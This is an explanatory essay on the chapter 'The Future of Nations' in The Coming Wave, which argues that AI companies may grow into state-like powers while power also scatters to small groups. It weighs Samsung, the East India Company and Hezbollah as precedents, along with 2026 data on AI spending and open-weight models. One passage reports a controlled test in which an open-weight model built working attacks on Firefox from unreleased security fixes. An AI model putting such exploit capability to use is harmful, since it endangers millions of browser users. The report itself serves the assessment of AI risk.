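# The Coming Wave on technology companies growing into state-like powers

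## The book and its view of the nation-state

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar predict that artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies will help a group of private companies grow beyond the size and reach of many nation-states. They also predict that the same technologies will spread other power among small groups that no longer need a large state to live well.

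Both predictions appear in the chapter "The Future of Nations". They depend on two ideas from earlier in the book: a view of what a state is for, and a belief that only states could keep the new technologies under control.

### The authors

Crown published *The Coming Wave* in the United States in September 2023, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain. Suleyman, a British AI entrepreneur, narrates the book in the first person. His co-author, Bhaskar, is a British writer and publisher whose earlier books are about publishing, curation and the future of big ideas.

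Before working in AI, Suleyman dropped out of Oxford, helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman led DeepMind's applied work and later moved to Google as a vice president for AI products and policy. He left in January 2022 and soon afterwards co-founded Inflection AI, which built a chatbot called Pi. He was running Inflection when the book came out. Since March 2024 he has been chief executive of Microsoft AI, the company's consumer AI division.

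Reviewers weigh the argument against Suleyman's career, which gives reasons both to trust it and to doubt it. He knows the boardrooms he writes about. But he has also worked for two of the giant companies whose growth is at issue, and a forecast that AI will remake the political order makes their product look more important. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede part of this in the opening chapter, where Suleyman admits he is biased on whether the subject matters. Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book, attributes its lack of detail on biology to Suleyman's background in AI.

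Suleyman's dealings with governments also shaped the book. In 2009 he worked on a project at the Copenhagen climate negotiations that gathered hundreds of NGOs and scientific experts, in the hope of presenting one coherent position to the 192 countries at the main summit. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that the participants could not agree on anything, and that Suleyman came away thinking the world's institutions for handling global problems were not fit for purpose. An influential minority in the technology industry would welcome the end of the nation-state, but Suleyman and Bhaskar oppose that minority outright. They consider the system flawed but want people to do everything they can to protect it, so they mean their prediction about companies growing into state-like powers as a warning.

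### The coming wave and containment

The Coming Wave defines a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology that grows out of a new general-purpose technology, one that makes many further inventions possible. One example is the car. Carl Benz patented his Motorwagen in 1886 but had sold only 69 vehicles by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Henry Ford's Model T and the moving assembly line followed, and the world now has some 2 billion combustion engines, in machines from lawnmowers to container ships. From cases like this, Suleyman and Bhaskar infer, as something close to a law, that a useful technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and so it spreads.

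The book's title refers to the next such spread of technology. Its, central technologies are AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living things), accompanied by robotics, quantum computing and new energy sources. The book argues that the wave is political because it reduces the money and effort needed to act on information, as the internet did for broadcasting it. A program can both describe a task and carry it out, and a machine on a laboratory bench can print DNA, which scientists could once only read.

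Four features make the wave hard to control. It is asymmetric, so a small actor can exploit a weak point in a much larger one. It develops very quickly, which *The Coming Wave* calls "hyper-evolution". Its technologies are "omni-use", with applications in both medicine and weaponry. They are also increasingly autonomous, so their makers cannot always predict what they will do.

The Coming Wave predicts both that power will scatter and that a few companies will outgrow states. Its law that technologies get cheaper and spread fits the first prediction better than the second. If everyone gets the tools, the companies that make them need some further advantage to pull ahead, and the book has to explain what that advantage is.

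Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. This includes laws, technical safety work such as an off switch, new forms of company ownership and international treaties. They think society needs all of these because inventors quickly lose control of their inventions. Gutenberg, for example, wanted to make money by printing Bibles, but his press helped bring about the Reformation.

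The Coming Wave describes a discouraging record of attempts to contain technology. Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because the nuclear powers pursued a policy of non-proliferation and partly because the weapons are complex and expensive to build. Moratoriums on chemical and biological weapons count as partial successes, as does the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer. But each of these efforts dealt with a narrow technology, and according to the book, nobody has yet halted the spread of a general-purpose one.

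The pressures in the other direction are also strong. Great powers compete, investors want returns, researchers publish openly, inventors want glory, and problems such as climate change call for new tools. The nation-state is the only institution Suleyman and Bhaskar think might hold these pressures back, but they add that states are already under heavy strain.

### The grand bargain

The state's claim to this role rests on what The Coming Wave calls the grand bargain. Citizens give the state a monopoly over the right to use force. In exchange, according to the book's glossary, they expect it to keep order and provide public services, which includes putting new technologies to use while limiting the harm they do. The chapter on the bargain adds that citizens can live with so much central power because checks and balances, redistribution and other institutions restrain it.

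*The Coming Wave* bases its view of the nation-state on the state's monopoly on force. It holds that history supports this premise, and that a state with wide latitude to enforce laws and develop its military is the surest route to peace and prosperity. A state that cannot protect its citizens from attack has broken its bargain with them, even if it provides good schools.

Sovereignty, the legal form of the same idea, is final legal authority over a territory, backed by the right to use force. FARSIGHT's *Who Runs the World?*, a 2024 essay from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies that takes up Suleyman's argument, traces the principle to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The essay treats nation-states as human constructs, relatively recent and perhaps temporary, and says their legitimacy rests on two promises, security and services. Separating the two is useful when considering companies,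 because a private company can deliver services on an enormous scale without any right to make law or use force.

The bargain also depends on people believing in it. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe governance as a collective fiction that works by consent. In a democracy, citizens have to trust that officials and generals will not abuse their positions, and that other people will pay their taxes. Suleyman and Bhaskar think this trust was weakening well before the latest AI systems. They point to rising inequality in Western countries, and to data from more than a hundred countries linking low social mobility with riots, strikes, assassinations and civil wars.

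Shocks that Suleyman and Bhaskar call fragility amplifiers add to this strain. Their leading example is WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017 and hit Britain's National Health Service. The attackers had adapted software that the US security services created and then lost to a leak or theft. Suleyman and Bhaskar put the damage at up to $8 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British hacker, found an unregistered web address in the program's code and bought it for $10.69, which gave him control of the virus while Microsoft released a fix. The example suits their argument because both promises failed together when a government lost control of a weapon and a public service stopped working.

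The other amplifiers include mass-produced disinformation, leaks from biological laboratories and the loss of jobs to automation. Job losses would weaken the bargain by cutting tax receipts just as more people needed welfare. This amplifier is the most contested, because economists such as David Autor argue that new technology consistently raises incomes and so creates demand for new work. The Coming Wave finds this implausible over the next couple of decades, because AI may compete with people across most office tasks and leave displaced workers with no better work to move to. The book's argument does not require every amplifier to occur, but the less automation reduces employment, the less fragile the state will be when large companies challenge it.

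### The stirrup

"The Future of Nations" opens with Suleyman and Bhaskar's account of how the stirrup led to feudalism. Soon after the stirrup reached Europe, Charles Martel, the eighth-century leader of the Franks, saw its potential for mounted soldiers. He used it to defeat the Saracens, the Muslim forces then in France, and drive them out. But heavy cavalry required expensive horses that ate a great deal and riders with years of training. To pay for them, Martel and his heirs seized land from the church and used it to raise a warrior elite, whose members owed the king armed service in return. This makeshift arrangement gradually became feudalism, which the book calls the dominant political form of the entire medieval period.

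The Coming Wave argues that a small technical change like the stirrup can create new centres of power and reorder a whole society, and that AI is a far bigger change.

The claim that the stirrup led to feudalism has a well-known source in *Medieval Technology & Social Change* (1962), where the historian Lynn White Jr argued for it at length. The select bibliography for *The Coming Wave* lists the book. Part of the idea, that Martel invented feudalism to meet the Saracen threat, dates from the nineteenth century, according to *The stirrup as a revolutionary device* (Dibon-Smith, 2012).

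Sloan (1994), in *The Stirrup Controversy*, grants that White may have dated the stirrup's arrival correctly but does not accept that the stirrup explains feudalism. Armies outside France used heavily armoured cavalry effectively without stirrups long before 700. After 700, some societies outside France had armoured cavalry with stirrups but did not become feudal. If Sloan is right, heavy cavalry did not need the stirrup, and the two together were not enough to produce feudalism. Sloan faults White for concentrating on the device and neglecting the more basic question of how armies relate to the societies that create them.

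The book's dates for feudalism are also a problem. A historian's post, acoup.blog's *Fireside Friday, July 12, 2024* (2024), defines feudalism as a hierarchy in which land grants bind military aristocrats to one another and oblige them to serve in war. On that definition, Martel's use of leases shows at most some early roots of the system, and the practice was sporadic. The post also dismisses as unworkable the popular habit of dating feudalism to the whole of the Middle Ages, from about 500 to 1500, which Suleyman and Bhaskar come close to doing.

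The Coming Wave loses its neatest example of a tiny cause with a vast effect to these objections. They still allow a weaker claim, that new technology can change what it costs to fight or govern and that rulers may then strike new deals to meet the cost. But even if the stirrup story is true, it is an odd guide to the future of technology companies. The winners in it are the riders who used the stirrup and the ruler who seized land to equip them, while the people who made stirrups gain nothing. AI companies could rival states only if they kept much of the benefit of their technology for themselves, so a better precedent would be one in which a technology's makers did that.

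### From fragile states to the dilemma

"The Future of Nations" is the third of four chapters in the part of the book called "States of Failure". The first two describe the grand bargain and the shocks that weaken it. In this one, Suleyman and Bhaskar look further ahead and expect instability to continue for decades as companies grow, governments use the same tools to increase their control, and small groups break away. Their examples range from Samsung and the East India Company to Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon. Because the forecast covers decades, testing it against three years of events can show little more than the direction of change.

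The next chapter, "The Dilemma", explains why the weakening of the state should matter even to readers who are not fond of governments. Containment needs a state that is strong enough to act and restrained enough for citizens to trust. If the state loses power, nobody may be able to prevent a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic. If governments respond to that danger by watching and controlling everyone, the result is an authoritarian dystopia. *The Coming Wave* also rejects giving up new technology as a way out, on the grounds that societies without it would stagnate and possibly collapse. The final part of the book instead proposes ten steps, beginning with technical safety research and extending to treaties and public pressure. The 2025 paperback adds an afterword and a new subtitle, *AI, Power and Our Future*.

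*The Coming Wave* calls today's giant companies "empires of a sort" and uses "state-like entities" for the small self-governing groups that Suleyman and Bhaskar expect to multiply. "Corporate quasi-state" is not one of the book's defined key terms, but it is a convenient name for a company that has resources on a state's scale and does some of a state's work, yet lacks sovereignty.

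## The case that companies will grow into state-like powers

*The Coming Wave* forecasts that AI companies will rival states. The forecast needs a reason why the makers of AI would gain from the changes it causes, since the makers of stirrups gained nothing from the feudalism that stirrups helped bring about. Suleyman and Bhaskar base their reason on an idea about what organisations are.

### From intelligence to power

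Suleyman and Bhaskar think the most powerful forces in the world are groups of people working towards a shared goal. A company, an army, a bureaucracy or even a market gathers large amounts of information, organises itself around a goal and gets better at reaching it. On this view, organisations are already a kind of artificial intelligence, and a machine intelligence is more like a huge bureaucracy than a human mind.

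If that is right, AI improves the company itself as well as its products. A capable AI system can help a mining company plan, negotiate, do research and manage its staff, whereas a better drill just helps it dig. Until now, a company that wanted more of these abilities had to hire people, who are scarce, take years to train and become harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. With AI, it can buy computing power and run more copies of the same system.

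Suleyman and Bhaskar expect returns on intelligence to "compound exponentially". They observe that in the last wave of technology many goods turned into services, and that all the big technology platforms now run large service businesses. *The Future of Nations (Ch11)* (2026), a chapter summary on the technology blog survival8, lists the three assets involved as the best models, the most data and the largest clusters of computers. A better model attracts more customers, who bring in money and data. The company spends the money on more computing power, which it uses with the data to train the next model. In time the gap between leaders and followers could become too wide to close.

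Compound growth produces that gap only if the leader's size makes it grow faster than its rivals. Suppose one company is worth 100 and another 50. If both grow by 20 percent a year, after ten years they are worth about 619 and 310, and the leader is still only twice as big. If the leader grows by 30 percent instead, it reaches about 1,379 and is more than four times as big. Size may well have this effect in AI, where a company pays once to train a model and can then sell it to any number of customers. But rivals can copy the leader's methods, and the book's law that useful technologies get cheaper and spread works in their favour.

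A company can outgrow a state more easily than it can outgrow a rival. Rich economies typically grow by 2 or 3 percent a year, so several evenly matched companies growing at 20 percent a year would all overtake many countries before long. Competition could still prevent this by forcing prices down, which would give customers most of the benefit.

Suleyman and Bhaskar are much surer that technology companies will challenge the state than they are about the outcome. They write that "we are not quite heading for a neocolonial East India Company 2.0", and they call it an "open question" how such companies will be governed and how they will capture or remake the state.

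### Public services from private companies

The last step in the argument is from wealth to the work of government. The book suggests that the new generation of companies could provide education and defence, and perhaps even currency and law enforcement. EBay and PayPal's system for settling disagreements between buyers and sellers handles about 60 million cases a year, which the book says is three times as many as the entire US legal system. Technology alone settles 90 percent of the eBay and PayPal cases.

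The number of cases is large, but most are small disputes, such as those over a parcel that never arrived. eBay can refund a buyer or close a seller's account, but it cannot seize a house or send anyone to prison, and a user who dislikes the result can usually still go to court or to arbitration. A company can therefore do much of a court's everyday work without having a court's authority.

Currency is a harder test, because states guard it closely. In 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it planned to run with partner companies. Facebook had more than two billion users, so the currency could have reached more people than any national one. Central banks and finance ministers objected at once. The project shrank, changed its name to Diem and sold its assets in early 2022 without launching. Facebook had the customers and the engineers, but it could not launch the currency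 without governments' permission.

In defence, companies have gone further. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk has said that he refused a Ukrainian request that year to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen decided whether an army could carry out an operation. The US Defense Department later signed a contract with SpaceX for the service in Ukraine, which gave a government some say over it. Of the four services, defence best supports the book's prediction. SpaceX gained its influence without holding any sovereign power, because the army had no good alternative.

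Education is the least convincing of the four. Churches, charities and businesses have run schools for centuries while states set the curriculum and the exams, and few people would call a private school a rival to the state.

### Samsung and the Korean state

The book uses Samsung, the largest chaebol in South Korea, to show that a company can already come close to a government. Samsung began in 1938, trading in noodles, vegetables and dried fish. The group now consists of more than 60 companies, and five branches of the founder's family control it. It makes phones, memory chips and ships, sells life insurance and runs a theme park. The book compares it to a parallel government and puts its size at up to 20 percent of the Korean economy.

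Others had made the comparison before. In December 2012 the *Washington Post* published an article headlined "In South Korea, the Republic of Samsung", a phrase Koreans already knew well. The Benton Institute's summary of the same title describes a "Samsung-only life", in which a family uses a Samsung credit card to buy a Samsung television for their Samsung-built apartment, where they watch a Samsung-owned baseball team. Critics told the newspaper that the company's influence "nearly matches that of the government". Carnegie Council (2018) later used the phrase as the title of an interview with Geoffrey Cain, a journalist who has written a book on Samsung. In Kyoto Journal's *The Chaebol*, Cain describes Samsung as a company that "essentially built an entire nation".

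But the state also built Samsung. General Park Chung-hee, who took power in 1961, nationalised the banks and directed cheap loans to companies that met his export targets. Exports rose from 4 percent of GDP in 1961 to more than 40 percent by 2016, according to CFR, the American foreign policy institute, and the chaebol grew along with them. The government could also take assets from companies, as it did in 1980, when a later military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, forced Samsung to hand over its television network to the state broadcaster. Samsung grew very large under a strong state that wanted it to, whereas *The Coming Wave* predicts that companies will grow as states weaken.

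### How large is Samsung?

The 20 percent figure is close to the group's revenue divided by Korea's GDP. Statista puts the 2022 revenue of Samsung's affiliates at about 486 trillion won, equal to 22.4 percent of GDP. The Korean press makes the same comparison. Dongwoo Lee's *Samsung Group's Significant Impact on the Korean Economy* reported that 22 Samsung companies had sales equal to 18 percent of GDP in the first half of 2018, under a headline that called this a share of GDP.

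GDP counts value added, so Samsung's revenue is not a share of it. If a company buys parts for 60 and sells the finished product for 100, it adds 40 to GDP, and its suppliers account for the other 60. Comparing revenue with GDP counts the parts again. The 2018 figure also adds up each Samsung company's separate accounts, so a screen that one affiliate sells to another is counted twice, first on its own and then as part of a phone. Some of the group's revenue also comes from factories abroad, whose output belongs to other countries' GDP. The Coming Wave makes a similar global comparison when it puts the revenues of the Fortune Global 500, the largest companies by sales, at 44 percent of world GDP.

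One can estimate a company's value added from the income it generates, by adding its operating profit, wages and depreciation (the yearly cost of wear on buildings and machines). The table shows this estimate for Samsung Electronics, by far the largest company in the group, in a bad year and in a record quarter.

| Samsung Electronics, trillion won | 2023 (full year) | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
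| Revenue | 259 | 195.3 |
| Operating profit | 6.6 | 107.4 |
| Wages and depreciation | about 77 | about 19 (at the 2023 rate) |
| Value added | about 84 | about 127 |
| South Korea's GDP | about 2,400 | about 690 (rough estimate) |
| Revenue as a percentage of GDP | 11 | 28 |
| Value added as a percentage of GDP | 3.5 | 18 |

Samsung Electronics accounted for about 3.5 percent of the Korean economy in 2023, and its value added was about a third of its revenue. If the rest of the group had a similar ratio, the group's 22.4 percent for 2022 would fall to about 7 percent, which is very large for one family's business but far below 20 percent.

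Samsung's profits had risen sharply by 2026 because companies building AI data centres were buying memory chips faster than anyone could make them. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports a third-quarter operating profit nearly nine times that of a year earlier. Chips earned 106.5 trillion won of the 107.4 trillion total. More than half of the company's revenue was profit, and all of that profit counts as value added.

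The GDP figure for 2026 is the least certain number in the table. It is based on a finance ministry statement, reported by Lee (2026) in *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast*, that national income of $40,000 per person in 2026 was "almost certain". With about 52 million people, that makes a little over $2 trillion a year, or 690 trillion won a quarter at the exchange rate Xinhua used. Income during the boom was probably higher, which would lower Samsung's share. Large bonuses would raise the share, since the estimate keeps wages at their 2023 level. Some of the value is also produced in factories abroad. A share of around 15 percent seems a safe estimate, and it covers only one company in the group. The book's figure was therefore far too high as a measure of value added when it appeared, but it was roughly right three years later.

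Edaily's *'반도체 산유국' 현실 되나…내년 GDP의 3분의 1 육박 전망도* (2026) reported a forecast that information technology manufacturing, which includes Samsung and its rival SK hynix, would make up nearly a third of Korea's GDP in 2027. Edaily compares the industry's role to that of oil in an oil-producing country. Lee's *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs* (2026) reported that chips made up 49 percent of Korean exports in October 2026, and that the central bank expected them to supply about half of that year's economic growth.

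Samsung's profits are some evidence for the argument about companies because Samsung, unlike the stirrup makers, is keeping a large part of the value of what it makes. But those profits come from a shortage and may not compound. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) reported that the purchasing power of Korea's national income rose 18.8 percent in a year, mainly because chip prices soared. The central bank expected the volume of output to grow by only about 3 percent in 2026. Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (2026) reported that supply would probably lag behind demand through 2027. Prices can still fall again, because memory makers have a long history of building too many factories after a boom, and 2023 was one of the bad years.

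Samsung's size also leaves it exposed to governments, including foreign ones. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, investors feared that Washington would restrict the building of data centres. Lee reported that South Korea's main share index fell more than 10 percent in three days, and Samsung's shares fell too.

### The jailing and pardon of Lee Jae-yong

South Korea has also tested its power over Samsung in the courts. In 2015 the group merged two of its companies, which strengthened the position of Lee Jae-yong, the founder's grandson, as heir to the group. The national pension fund, a shareholder in both companies, voted for the merger. Prosecutors later charged Lee with bribing a close friend of the president, Park Geun-hye, in return for the government's support. Police arrested him in February 2017, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison that August. An appeal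 court released him after about a year, but the Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, and he went back to prison in January 2021 with a sentence of two and a half years.

Lee Jae-yong served about seven months of his sentence before the government released him on parole. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in August 2022, and the justice ministry said the country needed business leaders to help it through an economic crisis. Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, had received two presidential pardons, including one in 2009 so that he could help South Korea win its bid to host the Winter Olympics. In a separate case over the merger, the courts cleared Lee Jae-yong of fraud, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2025.

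The Korean state has twice imprisoned the head of Samsung, its largest company, and no company can do that to a president. In that sense the state is clearly sovereign. But the government pardoned Lee because it thought the economy needed him, and the more the country depends on Samsung, the more reason it has to do so again. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's net income was about 32 trillion won lower than its operating profit, and most of the difference was probably tax. Those taxes help the state keep its side of the grand bargain, and it would lose some of that revenue if it weakened the company.

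### The East India Company

The Coming Wave names the East India Company as the extreme case of a company with state-like powers. Unlike Samsung, it had an army. In 1600 Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter that gave them a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters allowed their company to coin money, hold courts and make war on non-Christian rulers. Historians call it a company-state because it governed while also belonging to shareholders and paying them dividends.

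For its first century and a half, the East India Company governed mainly a few trading posts. That changed after its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, and the taxes paid for more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century the company had an army of about 200,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own.

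In a 2022 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Swati Srivastava used the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 to study how the company's view of its own authority changed. At first, the managers and shareholders described their sovereign powers as a privilege lent by the Crown and Parliament. As the company fought more wars and had to negotiate the peace afterwards, they increasingly claimed these powers as their own right. British politicians had tolerated a vague division of sovereignty, but when a company based in London made a rival claim, they began to insist that sovereignty was indivisible and belonged to the state.

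It took Parliament most of a century to enforce this. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. Parliament agreed, but in 1773 it passed a law that put the company's rule in India under some supervision. In 1784 it set up a board of ministers to oversee the company's political decisions. It ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and the company's remaining trade in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India and the company's army.

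The historian William Dalrymple wrote in the *Guardian* in 2015 that today's largest corporations are "tame beasts" compared with the East India Company. This seems right about force and territory. No technology company has a charter to wage war, and none claims sovereignty as a right, as the East India Company did when it finally provoked the British state. The book's "not quite" understates this difference.

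The comparison works better for political influence. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and it spent heavily on winning over others, which helps explain why reform was so slow. Dalrymple adds in his essay that a corporation will use all its resources to resist regulation. Parliament got its chance to reform the company in 1773 because the company had run out of money and asked for a loan. A government could not count on such a request from a company as profitable as Samsung was in 2026, and would have to rely on its courts and regulators alone to restrain it.

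## The case that power will scatter, and how both could happen

Suleyman and Bhaskar predict that technology companies will grow into state-like powers, but they also predict an opposite trend, in which power scatters among small groups. Their model for such a group is Hezbollah, the Shiite movement in Lebanon.

### Hezbollah as a state within a state

Hezbollah has its own army and holds seats in the Lebanese parliament. In the areas it controls, it runs schools, hospitals, health centres and water projects, and makes small loans. Suleyman and Bhaskar call it a "state within a state". It provides security and services but has no legal sovereignty.

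Hezbollah did this with ordinary technology and a lot of outside help. Iran has backed it since its beginnings in the 1980s, and American officials have put Iranian support at about $700 million a year. Few groups can find such a patron, but the book's argument implies that new technology could let them do without one.

survival8's summary of the chapter lists cheap solar energy, AI tutors, autonomous manufacturing, bioengineering tools and openly available AI models. Each could replace something that only a large organisation could once afford, such as a power grid or a school system. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that the price of solar energy fell from $4.88 per watt in 2000 to 38 cents in 2019. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to less than $1,000 by 2022.

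Falling prices help small groups most when they reduce fixed costs, which stay the same however many people use a service. Suppose a service has a fixed cost of $50 million a year, plus $100 for each user. In a country of 10 million people, the fixed cost adds $5 per person. In a town of 10,000 it adds $5,000, so the town has good reason to stay part of the country. If technology cuts the fixed cost to $500,000, it adds only $50 per person in the town, which could then manage alone.

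Some advantages of size would survive this change. A large country can tax its prosperous regions to rebuild one that a flood has destroyed, but a flooded town can tax only its own residents. Defence also differs from schooling because an army needs to be strong relative to its enemies, who can buy the new technology too. Hezbollah had a large stock of rockets, but Israel still killed much of its leadership in 2024.

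### Hezbollahization and the neo-medieval order

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the spread of state-like groups "Hezbollahization." They describe a "splintered, tribalized world" in which everyone has the latest technology and can live well without a nation-state. Their examples include many groups that are not militias, such as Catalan separatists, the hacker collective Anonymous and a corporation that builds luxury theme parks on a remote Pacific island. They also imagine billionaires and "latter-day prophets" running microstates.

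The book calls the result "neo-medieval", meaning an unstable patchwork of small political communities with many different constitutions. In the Middle Ages, a peasant might owe labour to a lord, a tithe to the church and obedience to a king, and none of the three had the final say on everything. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the political theorist Hedley Bull considered whether the world might return to such overlapping authority, in which nobody would hold sovereignty in the modern sense. According to survival8, the chapter also calls this process "turbo-balkanization", and it could bring both a burst of creativity and constant conflict.

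The process could also reinforce itself. People who stop using a state's services have less reason to pay its taxes. If many stop paying, the services get worse for everyone still using them, and more people have a reason to leave.

In the chapter's third part, Suleyman and Bhaskar expect governments to react by using the same technologies to tighten control. Around half of the world's billion surveillance cameras are in China, and many have built-in facial recognition. Chinese AI research also focuses more than Western research on areas such as object tracking and voice recognition. Suleyman and Bhaskar warn against treating this as only a Chinese problem, since countries including Ecuador and Ethiopia have imported the technology. They compare the result to a panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. A government with this much information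 could stop a breakaway group before it grew, so surveillance works against fragmentation.

### A few giants and many users

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect power to concentrate and fragment at the same time, and they cite the internet as a precedent. Everyone can build a website, they write, "but there's only one Google". Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes*, a page of passages readers copied from the book, includes their line that social media "created a few giants and a million tribes".

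Use of the web spread to billions of people while a few companies owned its most expensive parts. The two results were connected, because every new website made the web harder to search, so people depended more on the best search engine. A website cost a few dollars a month to run, but a rival to Google needed an index of the whole web, data centres to store it and enough users to attract advertisers.

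AI could develop in the same way. A community with solar panels, an AI tutor and a few robots would need its government less, but it would still have to buy chips. According to another passage on the Goodreads page, the American company NVIDIA designs most of the advanced chips for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those, and TSMC's chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. Every group that broke away from a state would become another customer of these companies and depend on them instead of a government, so fragmentation would add to concentration.

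Some users are more dependent than others. A customer who rents an AI model over the internet can lose access whenever the owner decides, much as Ukraine's army depended on Musk's decisions about Starlink. A group that downloads an open-weight model can keep its copy even if the developer later regrets the release, but it still needs computers to run the model, and these can be scarce even for the developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it was short of computing capacity, as Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot planned to release the weights later that month, which would let organisations with spare computers host the model themselves.

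Having a copy of a model also doesn't mean a group can make the next one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code so that others can replicate the work. Its examples of open-weight developers are all companies, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Small groups that want up-to-date models therefore rely on these companies to keep giving them away.

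### Spending on data centres

A few companies are paying most of the rising cost of making the best AI. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, July 2026) puts the expected spending for 2026 at $745 billion. Only the United States government spends that much on its armed forces.

The companies have also committed to spending far more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of these commitments for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet, which owns Google, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Meta accounts for more than $800 billion, so the two companies made over half of the commitments. The total is not comparable to an annual budget because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years. It also includes some spending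 unrelated to data centres.

The spending is adding computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. They also found that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

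These figures are good evidence that ownership is becoming concentrated, but weaker evidence for compounding returns on intelligence. For returns to compound, the profits from one generation of models have to pay for the next. Stanciuc reports that the spending at Alphabet and Meta has instead pushed their free cash flow below zero. This means the money they bring in doesn't cover their running costs and their spending on buildings and equipment, so they have to use savings or raise money from lenders and investors. Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative first, expects it to become positive again in 2028. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off.

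Few organisations could raise such sums, which is a sign of how powerful these companies are. But their growth now depends partly on other people's confidence in them, which could leave them as exposed as the East India Company was in 1772.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The evidence on fragmentation is about how good a model a small group can get for itself. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

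This lag has shown no clear trend. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. If compounding returns were already opening a gap that followers could not close, the lag should have grown. However, the leading companies may have better unreleased models, which Raschka's method cannot count.

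The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Raschka's overall figure. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. It had put earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind, so the gap may be narrowing.

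A model that is six months behind can still give a small group a lot of power. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, a web browser with more than 200 million users. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

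A steady lag is compatible with both of the book's forecasts. A company that sells AI needs a better model than its rivals have, so a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money. A village that wants a mathematics tutor only needs a model that is good enough. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, similarly describes a market in which the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

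The Firefox test is evidence that small groups can do damage, but Hezbollah also runs hospitals and water supplies, which takes land, trained staff and public trust. We can't infer much about whether small groups can acquire those from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### Could the double forecast be wrong?

A forecast that power will both concentrate and scatter could fit almost any outcome. The chapter's forecast would seem right if companies grew, if separatists succeeded, or if a government used cameras to subdue them all. Its defenders could always ask for more time. It can be proven wrong only if it specifies who will gain what as power concentrates and as it scatters.

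The claim for concentration is that a few companies will own the costly means of making AI and keep much of the profit. It would count against this claim if a newcomer with a modest budget built the best model, or if open-weight models came to trail the best closed models by only a few weeks and stayed that close, while competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of running it. A stock market crash would be much weaker evidence. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s ruined many investors, but the railways remained, and the surviving companies bought up weaker ones.

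The fragmentation claim is that groups will use the technology to live without a large state. It would be weakened if open models fell several years behind the leading ones, or if the main developers stopped releasing weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, so developers could stop releasing weights even if the models remained good. The claim would also fail if people had the tools but kept paying taxes, sending their children to state schools and calling the police. The number of recognised countries is a poor measure of fragmentation because it leaves out groups like Hezbollah. Tax receipts and the amount of territory outside government control would be better measures, if researchers could separate the effects of technology from those of war.

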